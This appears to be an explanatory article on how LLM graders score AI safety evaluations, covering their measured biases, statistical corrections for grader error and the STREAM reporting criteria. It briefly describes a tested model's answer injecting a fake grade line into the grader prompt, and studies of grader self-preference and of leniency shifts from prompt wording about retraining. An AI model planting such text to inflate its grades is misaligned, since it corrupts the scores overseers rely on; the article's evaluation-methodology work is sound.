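# Disclosing automated grading in AI evaluation results: proposed reporting standards and developer compliance

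## How automated grading produces a reported score

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of questions or tasks, score its output and publish a number, often a percentage. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release, partly to find out whether a model would help with dangerous requests or act outside its instructions. They publish the results in a model report, which some companies call a system card and others a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes scores for harmful requests, attempts to trick the model and behaviour in agent tasks, among other things.

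Many of the scores in such reports come from automated grading, in which no human judges whether each answer is correct. For free-text answers, the grader is usually a second language model, called a model grader, autograder, LLM judge or LLM-as-a-judge. The score then depends on both the model that answered and the model that graded, so a reader who knows nothing about the grader cannot judge how reliable the score is. Several standards and official documents now call on developers to disclose details of the grader. One is STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations.

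### Who or what marks the answer

In the simplest case, multiple choice, a program compares the chosen letter with the key. A rule-based grader does the same for any answer a fixed test can check, such as a number, an exact phrase, or code that must pass unit tests. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a rule-based grader that extracts 42 from "The answer is 42". If the expected pattern is missing, the grader marks the response incorrect, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero.

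Human experts can mark anything, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that having them grade every response was too slow and too expensive. Their paper, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describes practice at AISI before February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. They also note that experts make mistakes and disagree with each other.

Model graders are used to mark answers that rule-based graders cannot, with uneven results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 single-choice questions and a written judgment. The models did well enough on the questions, but none passed the written part, where the model grader's marks often diverged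 from those of the official examining committee. Three candidates in one exam are thin evidence about graders in general, but the disagreement arose on the kind of answer that model graders are needed for.

Much safety testing asks for answers of that kind. An answer to an open biology question may run to several hundred words and has many acceptable wordings. Refusals are hard to match because a model can decline outright, answer half the question, or steer towards something safer, and no fixed phrase catches all of these. Tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) often use transcripts, the records of what an agent did over many steps. A program can check whether a file has disappeared, but hardly whether the user would have regarded the deletion as authorised. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the model grader therefore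 receives a whole transcript and one item of a rubric (the written criteria by which an answer earns points), and returns a yes or no with a short justification.

### From one answer to a percentage

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the work of a model grader as a function:

$$(\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) = E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R})$$

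The grader takes the answer under test $\mathcal{X}$, the criteria $\mathcal{C}$, an optional reference answer $\mathcal{R}$, and the mode $\mathcal{T}$, which sets whether it scores one answer alone, compares two, or ranks a list. It returns a result $\mathcal{Y}$, an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ and feedback $\mathcal{F}$, but only $\mathcal{Y}$ is used to calculate the percentage.

Suppose the tested model writes a 300-word answer to an open-ended biology question. Before that answer counts toward a published score, the testers make at least eight choices that can change the score: the grader model and its version, any fine-tuning or tools, the prompt, the rubric, the number of samples, the rule for combining them, how to handle refusals, and how to handle grader output that the software cannot read.

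If a tester doesn't name a grader, the tested model grades its own answers unless a setting forbids it, according to AISI's *Model Grading*, a page of the Inspect documentation. Other testers choose a grader based on evidence. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, three legal experts graded the responses to at least a tenth of the questions in each field of law, and the model whose scores correlated best with theirs, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, became the grader. Providers update models without changing their names, so the study of agent transcripts lists a dated identifier or an access date for its graders. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on marked examples) or giving it a tool such as web search would also make it a different grader.

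The grader then receives a prompt with the question, the marking guidance and the answer. In an example printed by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, the grader must reason step by step and finish with C for correct, P for partially correct, I for incorrect or N for no answer. It must also treat the guidance as exhaustive, accept synonyms, and choose N whenever it is unclear whether an answer amounts to a refusal. Under that last instruction, a hesitant but useful answer counts as a refusal. Asking for reasoning and adding worked examples improved the AISI grader more than any other change.

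This prompt includes the tested model's text, which can interfere with the grade. For instance, an answer might contain the line "GRADE: C". Inspect counters this by reading only the last grade in the grader's output and by marking the boundaries of each field with a random code that the tested model could not have known.

Testers can then repeat both the answering and the grading. AISI typically drew five answers per question and averaged their grades, since a model's answers vary between attempts. Grades can vary too. By default, Inspect runs the grader with the provider's own settings, which often means some randomness and no fixed seed, so borderline grades can change between runs. Testers can grade the same answer several times and keep the most frequent grade. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that five repeats were often enough, with steeply diminishing returns after ten. Testers can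 also use a panel of different models, in which case Inspect leaves the answer unscored unless more than half of the panel agrees.

Finally the software turns letters into numbers, and small settings have large effects here. AISI's *Custom Scorers* warns that a label Inspect does not recognise, such as "pass", becomes 0 unless the tester supplies a conversion. Even with the right conversion, the rule for combining grades is open. Take five answers to the biology question with the grades C, C, P, I and N:

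| Rule | Score for the question |
|---|---|
| Partial answers count half, refusals count as zero | 50% |
| Partial answers count as wrong, refusals count as zero | 40% |
| Partial answers count half, refusals drop out | 62.5% |
| Best of five answers | 100% |

All four rules have defenders. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen like to see the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model attempted, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. They also accept that the best of several answers may be more informative in some risk scenarios, presumably those in which a malicious user can ask again.

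Grader failures need a separate rule. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example in which four questions produce four different outcomes: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, a software error and a verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect excludes the last two and reports an accuracy of 0.5. Unlike a refusal, which stays in the denominator and scores zero, a failed grading is excluded from the denominator. If the failures cluster on long or unusual answers, the reported percentage describes an easier or harder test than the one the developer set, and readers would need the count of unscored answers to notice.

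Careful testers check the grader against experts, a step called grader validation. AISI typically had experts grade 50 answers per question set from each new system, then compared their grades with the automated ones. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Finished question sets usually reached 0.75 to 0.90. The effect of the remaining disagreement on a score depends on whether the grader's errors tend to go in one direction, and several studies have found that they do.

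### Measured biases

The best-known bias is self-preference, a grader's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported it for summaries of news articles and linked it to the models' ability to recognise their own text. That result has not held up well. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran that study and three others with a control that the originals lacked. A grader may vote for its own wrong answer because it finds the question too hard to judge. They therefore replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the difference between the two voting rates as self-preference. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained. None remained on the 2024 summarisation data, although that part of the test used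 at most 173 inferior summaries per model and dataset. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, several larger models still showed self-preference, at 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Self-preference can also occur when a grader judges whether one answer meets one criterion instead of choosing between two answers, though this narrower task might seem to leave less room for bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as rubric graders. They first used coding problems, where unit tests show whether the code works, and measured how often a grader marked a test item as passed when the code had failed it. They divided the rate for the grader's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for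 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, because its verdicts were right 97 percent of the time and the ratio grows large when a grader hardly ever errs on other models' code. But it stayed above 7 in three of four difficulty bands, so hard questions alone do not explain it.

The study's second result is closer to what a model report contains, because it uses HealthBench, a benchmark on which OpenAI reports scores in the GPT-6 Astra card. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics that include matters of judgment such as tone. Beyond its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bias. The study compared these grades with the majority vote of five models, not with the judgments of human doctors. If anything, this understates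 the bias, because the panel included models related to the graders. In a separate test on instruction-following, using a five-model panel as the grader reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

Hiding from a grader which model wrote an answer does not reliably remove the grader's bias toward its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders ranked that same answer, and concealing the names removed only about 8 percent of the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference under blind conditions when ten models graded sets of story constraints picked from a common pool, which carried no writing style. Adding labels that read "self" or "other" then moved scores up or down regardless of who had made the selection. Both results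 can be explained if graders respond partly to familiar style and partly to the label. In that case, a developer's assurance that grading was blind addresses only the effect of the label.

The wording of the prompt can also bias a grader. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same 1,520 responses under four versions of the instructions, for 18,240 judgments in all. The versions differed by a single sentence about consequences, for example that low scores would lead to retraining or that high scores would put the model in front of millions of users. The largest shift occurred on subtly harmful responses, where a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1 percent unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3 percent after the sentence about wide deployment. Verdicts became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 combinations of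 grader, dataset, response type and framing. Because it includes the combinations with no change, that count somewhat overstates the evidence for leniency, and the shifts on overtly harmful responses were mixed. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone who read the grader's explanations but not the prompt would have missed the cause.

There is some reassuring evidence that model rankings can stay almost the same when the grader changes. For *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three graders from different companies applied the same rubrics to answers from 11 models. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.75 to 0.77, and their rankings of the models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. *SLS-Bench* (2026), which tests summaries of computer incident logs, found a rank correlation of 0.98 between two graders across 14 models.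 However, the mean scores from those two graders differed by up to 0.12. *SLS-Bench* used the second grader because the first was slightly too strict and refining the rubric had not fixed the problem. Such a shift in scores is tolerable for a leaderboard, but developers often have to state in a safety report whether a model has passed a fixed level of capability or harm, and that depends on the scores themselves.

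### Why readers cannot repeat the grading

An outsider who doubts a score in an academic paper can sometimes redo the work. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) print their 17-category, 45-point rubric and report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every project three times. They note that the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the same company as the grader. They also checked the grader against 40 human-graded student projects, using GPT-5.2 as a second grader for comparison.

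Model reports rarely allow this. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI built its main tests of harmful requests around difficult conversations from the use of its products, and outsiders do not have access to those conversations. It tested the model without the surrounding safeguards that customers get. A response passes if OpenAI's own safety policies permit it. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards. A reader with both the new card and an earlier one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model improved or the grader changed, and must rely on what the developer writes about the grader.

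## What a grader's error rates do to a reported score

A model grader can fail a correct answer, which lowers the reported score, or pass an incorrect one, which raises it. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. In practice, human experts judge which answers are correct, so any mistakes they make affect both rates.

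### From the true rate to the reported one

If p is the true share of correct answers, then

$$\text{reported pass rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first term covers the correct answers that the grader passes, and the second covers the incorrect answers that it passes by mistake.

Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 25 percent on a biology test would signal a dangerous capability. The model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, and the grader has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The grader passes 180 of the 200 correct answers and 80 of the 800 incorrect ones. The reported score is therefore 26 percent, above the threshold, although the model's true score is 20 percent.

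A strict grader instead makes the reported score too low. If the true rate is 30 percent, sensitivity is 70 percent and specificity is 98 percent, then out of 1,000 answers the grader passes 210 of the 300 correct ones and 14 of the 700 incorrect ones. The reported score is 22.4 percent, and the developer concludes that the model is below a threshold it has already crossed.

| True pass rate | Reported, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity | Reported, with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity |
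|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 14% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 26% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 34% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 74% | 56.4% |

The first grader awards 10 percent to a model that gets nothing right. It also shrinks differences, since a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 8. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

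$$\frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{2 - \text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}}$$

The reported score is too high when the true rate is below that point, which is 50 percent for the first grader and about 6 percent for the second, and too low when the true rate is above it. On a test where most answers are incorrect, specificity affects the score more than sensitivity does. At a true rate of 20 percent, losing one point of specificity adds 0.8 points to the score, while losing one point of sensitivity subtracts only 0.2.

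A reader who knows both rates can run the formula backwards:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The corrected score is 0.16 divided by 0.80, or 20 percent, for the first grader and 0.204 divided by 0.68, or 30 percent, for the second. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders.

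The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100 percent, and it is unreliable if the sum is only slightly higher. With both at 60 percent, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point change in the reported score moves the corrected score by five points. The corrected score can also be negative, as when a reported 5 percent and a specificity of 90 percent give about minus 6 percent. Chance can cause this when the samples are small; otherwise, the grader made false passes less often on this test than during validation.

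Error rates can also differ between tested models, as the studies of self-preference suggest. For example, two models might both answer 20 percent of questions correctly, while the grader's specificity is 90 percent for one and 85 percent for the other, which is from the grader's own model family. Their reported scores would be 26 and 30 percent. Correcting both scores with a single pair of error rates, averaged over the two models, would not remove that gap.

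### What a single agreement figure leaves out

Testers usually summarize a grader's validation in one number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers on which the grader and the expert agree, but it does not distinguish false passes from false fails. If a grader is 80 percent accurate on a test with a true pass rate of 20 percent, the reported score could be anywhere from 0 percent, if every error is a false fail, to 40 percent, if every error is a false pass.

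Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for agreement by chance. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI systems in companies, gives the usual definition:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if grader and expert kept their own pass rates but assigned passes at random. If the true pass rate, as judged by the experts, is 20 percent, the grader with both rates at 90 percent passes 26 percent of answers and agrees with the experts on 90 percent. By chance, both would pass an answer 5.2 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.26) and both would fail it 59.2 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.74). Chance agreement is therefore 64.4 percent, and kappa is about 0.72.

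If the same grader marks a harder test, on which only 5 percent of answers are correct, it still agrees with the experts on 90 percent of answers. But chance agreement rises to 82.4 percent, because almost all answers fail, and kappa drops to about 0.43. Under *EnterpriseVal*, a score counts toward a decision only if kappa is at least 0.6, and otherwise the testers must revise the rubric. They would keep the rubric on the first test and revise it on the second, although the grader's error rates are the same on both. The revision might still be worthwhile, because the grader marks 14 percent of answers on the second test as correct, nearly three times the true rate. The low kappa reflects a real problem here, but a reader can't tell from 0.43 alone whether the grader is poor or the test is hard.

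Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a grader's errors. The strict grader from the second example has a kappa of about 0.73 at a true rate of 30 percent. This differs by 0.01 from the other grader's kappa, even though one grader's errors put a safe model over the threshold and the other's keep a dangerous model under it.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design molecular cloning experiments, shows that kappa can differ even when agreement is nearly the same. Its developers had a second model grader, Claude Mythos 5.1, regrade the attempts of six systems and compared its verdicts with the outcomes they had reported. Agreement was 85.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 85.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5's, but kappa was 0.72 and 0.67, respectively. Almost all of that difference in kappa must come from how often the two graders passed each system's work. Across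 all 387 regraded attempts, agreement was 89.7 percent and kappa was 0.76, but agreement was much higher on tasks with experimental records (99.3 percent) than on construction tasks (84.4 percent). No human experts took part in this comparison, so it cannot reveal mistakes that both graders make.

A grader can have a perfect rank correlation with experts and still produce a different pass rate. Spearman's coefficient, the common version of rank correlation, compares only the order in which two graders place the answers. Suppose experts score five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and a grader gives every answer two points more. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, but if the pass mark is 5, the experts pass two answers and the grader passes four.

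Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, measured this gap by comparing the scores of 33 model grader set-ups with 4,501 ratings by American workers. The workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 means usable without edits. Every set-up ranked pairs of answers as the workers did more often than chance, and 25 did so for at least 60 percent of pairs, with ties counting half. The workers accepted 61.1 percent of the answers, while the graders' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. On average, 29 of the 33 set-ups gave lower scores than the workers.

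A grader can also be nearly right on average and still pass too many answers. In that study, GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but its pass rate was 17.3 percentage points too high because its scores bunched around the pass mark. Only one worker rated each answer, the workers' experience was self-reported, and many of the set-ups were variants of one another. These limits don't plausibly explain a spread of 95 points.

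In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, a study of answers about heart failure, model graders closely matched the human ranking of the tested models but generally gave higher scores than the human graders did.

### How biology graders have done against experts

For chemical and biological risk, the relevant graders mark long laboratory protocols. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, built one at RAND, an American research organisation, and used it to score protocols that 11 models wrote for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest. According to the study's summary, the grader reached parity with human experts in preliminary checks, but determining its accuracy would take a more rigorous study. A reader cannot use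 "parity" in any of the formulas above because it is not a measured error rate.

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink of AISI, describes a test that asks for complete instructions for modifying the chloroplast genome of a petunia, a harmless task that requires some of the same planning and laboratory knowledge as a harmful one. The grader works through a rubric with levels from 0 to 10 and stops at the first unmet requirement. It grades each answer ten times, and the median is the score. An answer that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model of late 2024 on this task, gave feasible answers 86 percent of the time.

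Experts then regraded a small subset of the answers the grader had called feasible, and downgraded more than 70 percent of them. A frequent cause was a requirement to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene. The grader tended to accept a generic vector, but the experts did not. The experts had stuck closely to the rubric, so the disagreement did not come from their own standards of quality.

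How much this lowers the 86 percent is hard to say. A downgraded answer may have dropped from 8 to 6 and stayed feasible. In the worst case, if every downgrade took an answer below 5 and o1-preview's answers were downgraded at the same rate as the rest, fewer than 26 of the 86 points would remain. The experts saw only answers that the grader had passed. That is sensible if false alarms are the main worry, but it doesn't show how many feasible answers the grader failed. This kind of check measures the share of passes that are correct, which is not enough to calculate sensitivity or specificity. Pencharz and colleagues also mention that their automated results correlated strongly with expert grades after several rounds of work on the rubric and the prompt. The two findings are compatible because the petunia grader's leniency would hardly affect a correlation.

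In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), which presents a system for automating biomedical research, three experts reviewed a model grader's verdicts on 18 protocols, all written with GPT-4o. By majority vote, they found 80.4 percent of the verdicts correct. The figure ranged from 71.3 to 91.1 percent across five aspects of quality and was highest for completeness, the aspect on which the experts agreed least with each other. The experts could see the grader's verdicts and reasoning as they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Like any accuracy figure, 80.4 percent does not show whether the grader was too generous or too strict.

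### How much a small sample can establish

Even a well-designed validation leaves the error rates uncertain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) includes invented passages to show developers what good reporting looks like. In one of them, three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their average rank correlation with the model grader is about 0.8. The passage does not give the counts, so suppose that about a fifth of the answers were correct and that the grader was the first one from above. The results might then look like this:

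| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| Experts: incorrect | 15 | 139 | 154 |
| Total | 49 | 143 | 192 |

Sensitivity is 34 out of 38, or 89 percent, estimated from only the 38 correct answers in the sample of 192. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of its value times one minus its value, divided by the number of cases. For 90 percent and 38 cases this is about 4.9 points, so the usual 95 percent interval extends about 10 points either way. Its upper end is 99 percent, which is optimistic for a grader that marked four correct answers wrong. The Wilson interval, which *EnterpriseVal* recommends for proportions near 0 or 1, runs from about 76 to 96 percent. Specificity is estimated from the other 154 answers and is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

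If the grader passes 26 percent of the 1,920 answers, the correction gives a true rate of about 20 percent. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use combines the uncertainty from the test and both error rates, giving an interval of about 6 points either way. The true rate could be between 14 and 26 percent, a range that still includes a threshold of 25 percent. Although specificity is the better measured of the two rates, it contributes roughly two thirds of the uncertainty because it applies to four fifths of the answers.

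An uncorrected score can look far more certain than it is. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones, Lee and colleagues found that the ordinary 95 percent interval around the grader's raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates near the point where the grader's errors cancel out. That interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled but not for the grader's mistakes. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time but was wider. When they applied the method to real human votes on chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

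Once experts have graded a sample, using the automated grader as well may not improve the estimate. In the example, the 192 expert grades alone give a true rate of 19.8 percent, plus or minus 5.6 points. That margin is slightly narrower than the corrected score's, even though the corrected score uses ten times as many answers. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the correction improves on expert grading alone. For a grader with both rates at 90 percent, the true rate must be between about 17 and 83 percent, and the grader must also mark a very large number of answers. None of the seven graders they tried on the chatbot votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Pass rates on tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers hope will be near zero, are often outside the 17 to 83 percent range.

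### Correcting the score with a human-graded subset

The correction above uses expert grades only to estimate the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them more directly. The testers first have experts grade a random subset of the answers. They then compare the pass rates of experts and grader on that subset, and apply the difference to the grader's pass rate on the remaining answers:

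$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{grader's rate on the rest} + (\text{experts' rate} - \text{grader's rate on the subset})$$

In the example, the experts pass 38 of the 192 answers and the grader passes 49, so the grader overstates the pass rate by 11 answers, or 5.7 percentage points. If it passes 26 percent of the other 1,728 answers, subtracting those 5.7 points gives a corrected rate of 20.3 percent. The interval around that rate is plus or minus 4.8 points, compared with 5.6 for the expert grades alone. To get the same precision without the grader, the testers would have needed about 260 expert grades instead of 192.

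The gain shrinks as the grader gets worse, because the differences between grader and expert then vary more from answer to answer. Lyu and Thompson tried the method on their workplace ratings and found at most small gains in precision. But *EnterpriseVal* describes the estimate as unbiased whatever the grader's accuracy, and this holds if the subset is drawn at random from the answers that the score covers.

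The difference method fails if the testers pick the subset in some other way. Suppose they assemble 96 correct and 96 incorrect answers to measure both kinds of error. The grader with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity fails about ten correct answers and passes about ten incorrect ones. These mistakes cancel, so the difference is zero and the method leaves the reported 26 percent unchanged. The formula with sensitivity and specificity still gives 20 percent, because neither rate depends on how many correct answers the subset contains. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. Testers often build a validation set once, in advance, and the share of correct answers changes with every new model.

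Their preferred formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that the grader's error rates on correct and incorrect answers are the same in the validation set as in the test. This may not be true if the validation set is old. Pencharz and colleagues observed that problems with a rubric tend to surface as new models write more detailed answers, so a grader can encounter answers that are wrong in new ways. Lee and colleagues discuss letting the error rates depend on features such as answer length, but then experts have to grade enough answers of each kind. Having experts grade a fresh random sample of the new model's answers avoids both problems but takes more of their time.

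### Estimating bias with a regression model

Neither correction explains why a grader disagrees with experts. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regression model for this purpose, developed at AISI. Its examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but are not evidence about any real grader.

The tester starts with answers that both a human and the model grader have scored, 100 of them in the paper's main example, on a scale from 1 to 10. The regression assumes that every score reflects an underlying quality on a continuous scale, which cut-off points divide into the ten grades. In its simplest form the underlying value for score i is

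$$\phi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_i + \beta_2 M_i$$

where $G_i$ is +1 if the model grader gave the score and −1 if the human did, and $M_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which of two tested models wrote the answer. Fitting the regression yields an estimate of each coefficient with a range of plausible values. Twice $\beta_1$ is the gap between the model grader and the human. If the whole range for that gap lies below zero, the grader is systematically too strict. Twice $\beta_2$ is the gap in quality between the two tested models, estimated in the same step with the grader's overall strictness taken into account.

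The tester can add terms to the statistical model to look for specific patterns in the grading. A separate coefficient for each pairing of grader and tested model shows whether a grader favours models from its own family. A term for answer length shows whether it favours long answers, and a coefficient for each question shows whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few questions. After each addition, the tester checks whether the larger statistical model fits the data better than the smaller one.

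In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha for the simulated graders was below zero, worse than chance, which would normally lead a tester to discard the grader. Alpha rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency or strictness, because the graders had mostly agreed on which answers were better and had differed by a steady offset. A tester cannot tell from alpha alone whether a grader has a steady offset or marks at random. The tester can subtract a steady offset or adjust the prompt, but random marking calls for repeated grading or a better grader.

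The coefficients are on a log-odds scale, so testers have to convert them into scores to judge their size. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 as negligible. An increase of 0.18 raises a pass rate of 20 percent to 23 percent. That difference may be negligible when comparing two chatbots, but it matters when the threshold is 25 percent.

### The figures a reader needs

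Both corrections require the reported pass rate, the number of answers it is based on, and four counts from the validation: answers that the grader and experts both passed, answers that both failed, answers that only the grader passed, and answers that only the experts passed. Sensitivity, specificity, kappa and all the intervals can be calculated from these numbers. A developer can instead publish sensitivity and specificity directly, provided the report also gives the number of correct answers used to estimate sensitivity and the number of incorrect answers used to estimate specificity.

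To interpret the validation counts, readers have to know whether the experts graded a random sample of this model's answers to this test, what score counted as a pass, and how many answers never received a grade. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to grade 63 of 450 attempts under its own safety policy, and the agreement figures exclude those attempts. Readers also need to know how many experts there were and how well they agreed with each other, since the calculations treat their verdicts as the truth. A regression also requires the individual scores, which a developer could publish without the answers. For the invented biology test, the numbers would fit on one line: 26 percent of 1,920 answers passed, with validation counts of 34, 4, 15 and 139.

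## What STREAM asks chemical and biological evaluations to disclose

Readers can do the calculations above only if developers publish the numbers behind them. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists what a developer should publish about its tests for chemical and biological misuse, including details of the grader. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors released version 1 in August 2025 in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Two of them, Tom Reed and Luca Righetti, work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Another, Seth Donoughe, helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that several developers use.

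STREAM grew out of a checklist that Righetti had developed for analysing test reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The three lead authors each extended it independently, drawing on gaps they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. In response, they dropped or changed criteria that seemed to require sensitive information, and adjusted others to limit the workload. The companies whose reports STREAM would assess therefore helped shape its criteria, which probably made it more practical and perhaps more lenient.

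Version 1 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. It was not meant to be sufficient for red teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model, or for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The paper adds some preliminary advice for uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them.

### Twenty-eight criteria and three grades

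The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to explain, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, what score would be a warning, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the rubric, and who or what graded |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and what the testers did to get its best performance |
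| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How humans did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

Tests do not normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three of the nine grading criteria apply only if humans graded the answers, and another three only if a model did. Neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Three of the baseline criteria apply only if humans also took the test, and two only if they did not. A model-graded test with a human baseline therefore has to meet 23 criteria, and a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

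Rule-based graders do not fit this scheme well. Under the criteria for automated grading, developers first state which base model did the grading, but a program that matches text or runs unit tests has none. The closest requirement for such a program is 2(ii), on answer formats, under which the developer must point out any scoring details that readers would not expect but would need to repeat the test. According to a footnote, the word "accuracy" can be too vague, and developers may have to specify, for instance, that they counted only exact matches.

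Each criterion lists minimum details and further details for full credit. A developer scores 0 if it omits any of the minimum details, 0.5 if it gives them all, and 1 if it also gives all or most of the further details. Scorers grade each chemical or biological test in the model report separately, but apply the criteria on interpreting results once to the whole report.

McCaslin and colleagues give every criterion the same weight. They consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it misses full credit on any criterion (presumably any that applies). They award half points to recognize incomplete efforts made in good faith. On a test with 23 criteria, the three about the model grader make up 13 percent of the available points. A developer could say nothing about the grader and still have a chart that looks mostly complete, although its report would count as insufficient.

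STREAM is also meant to produce similar results across scorers. To check this, five people scored two recent model reports with a nearly final version, and the wording was then clarified. The paper gives no agreement statistic for the five, though STREAM would require one from a developer whose test was graded by five people. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, later applied the finished version to published reports and still found some subjective judgement unavoidable.

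### The three criteria for model graders

| Criterion | Minimum (0.5 points) | Further details for full credit (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 2(v-a) Identity | Name the base model | State whether the grader was the plain base model or a modified one, and describe any modification |
| 2(v-b) Process | Describe the rubric and instructions, and how the grader judged the answers | Print an example prompt, state whether the grader scored each answer more than once, and if so explain how the scores were combined |
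| 2(v-c) Validation | State whether the developer compared the grader with humans, with another model grader, or with nothing; if with humans, give their number and qualifications | Give an agreement statistic and state whether the comparison covered the whole test or a part of it; if there was no comparison, briefly explain why |

STREAM sets a low minimum for identifying the model. It gives "GPT-4o" and "Gemini 2.5" as examples of an adequate name, though Gemini 2.5 is a family of models that differ in size and ability. The criterion doesn't require a date or version number, even though providers update models without renaming them. Developers are evidently meant to give a version, however, because the paper's fill-in template has a blank for the base model "incl. version".

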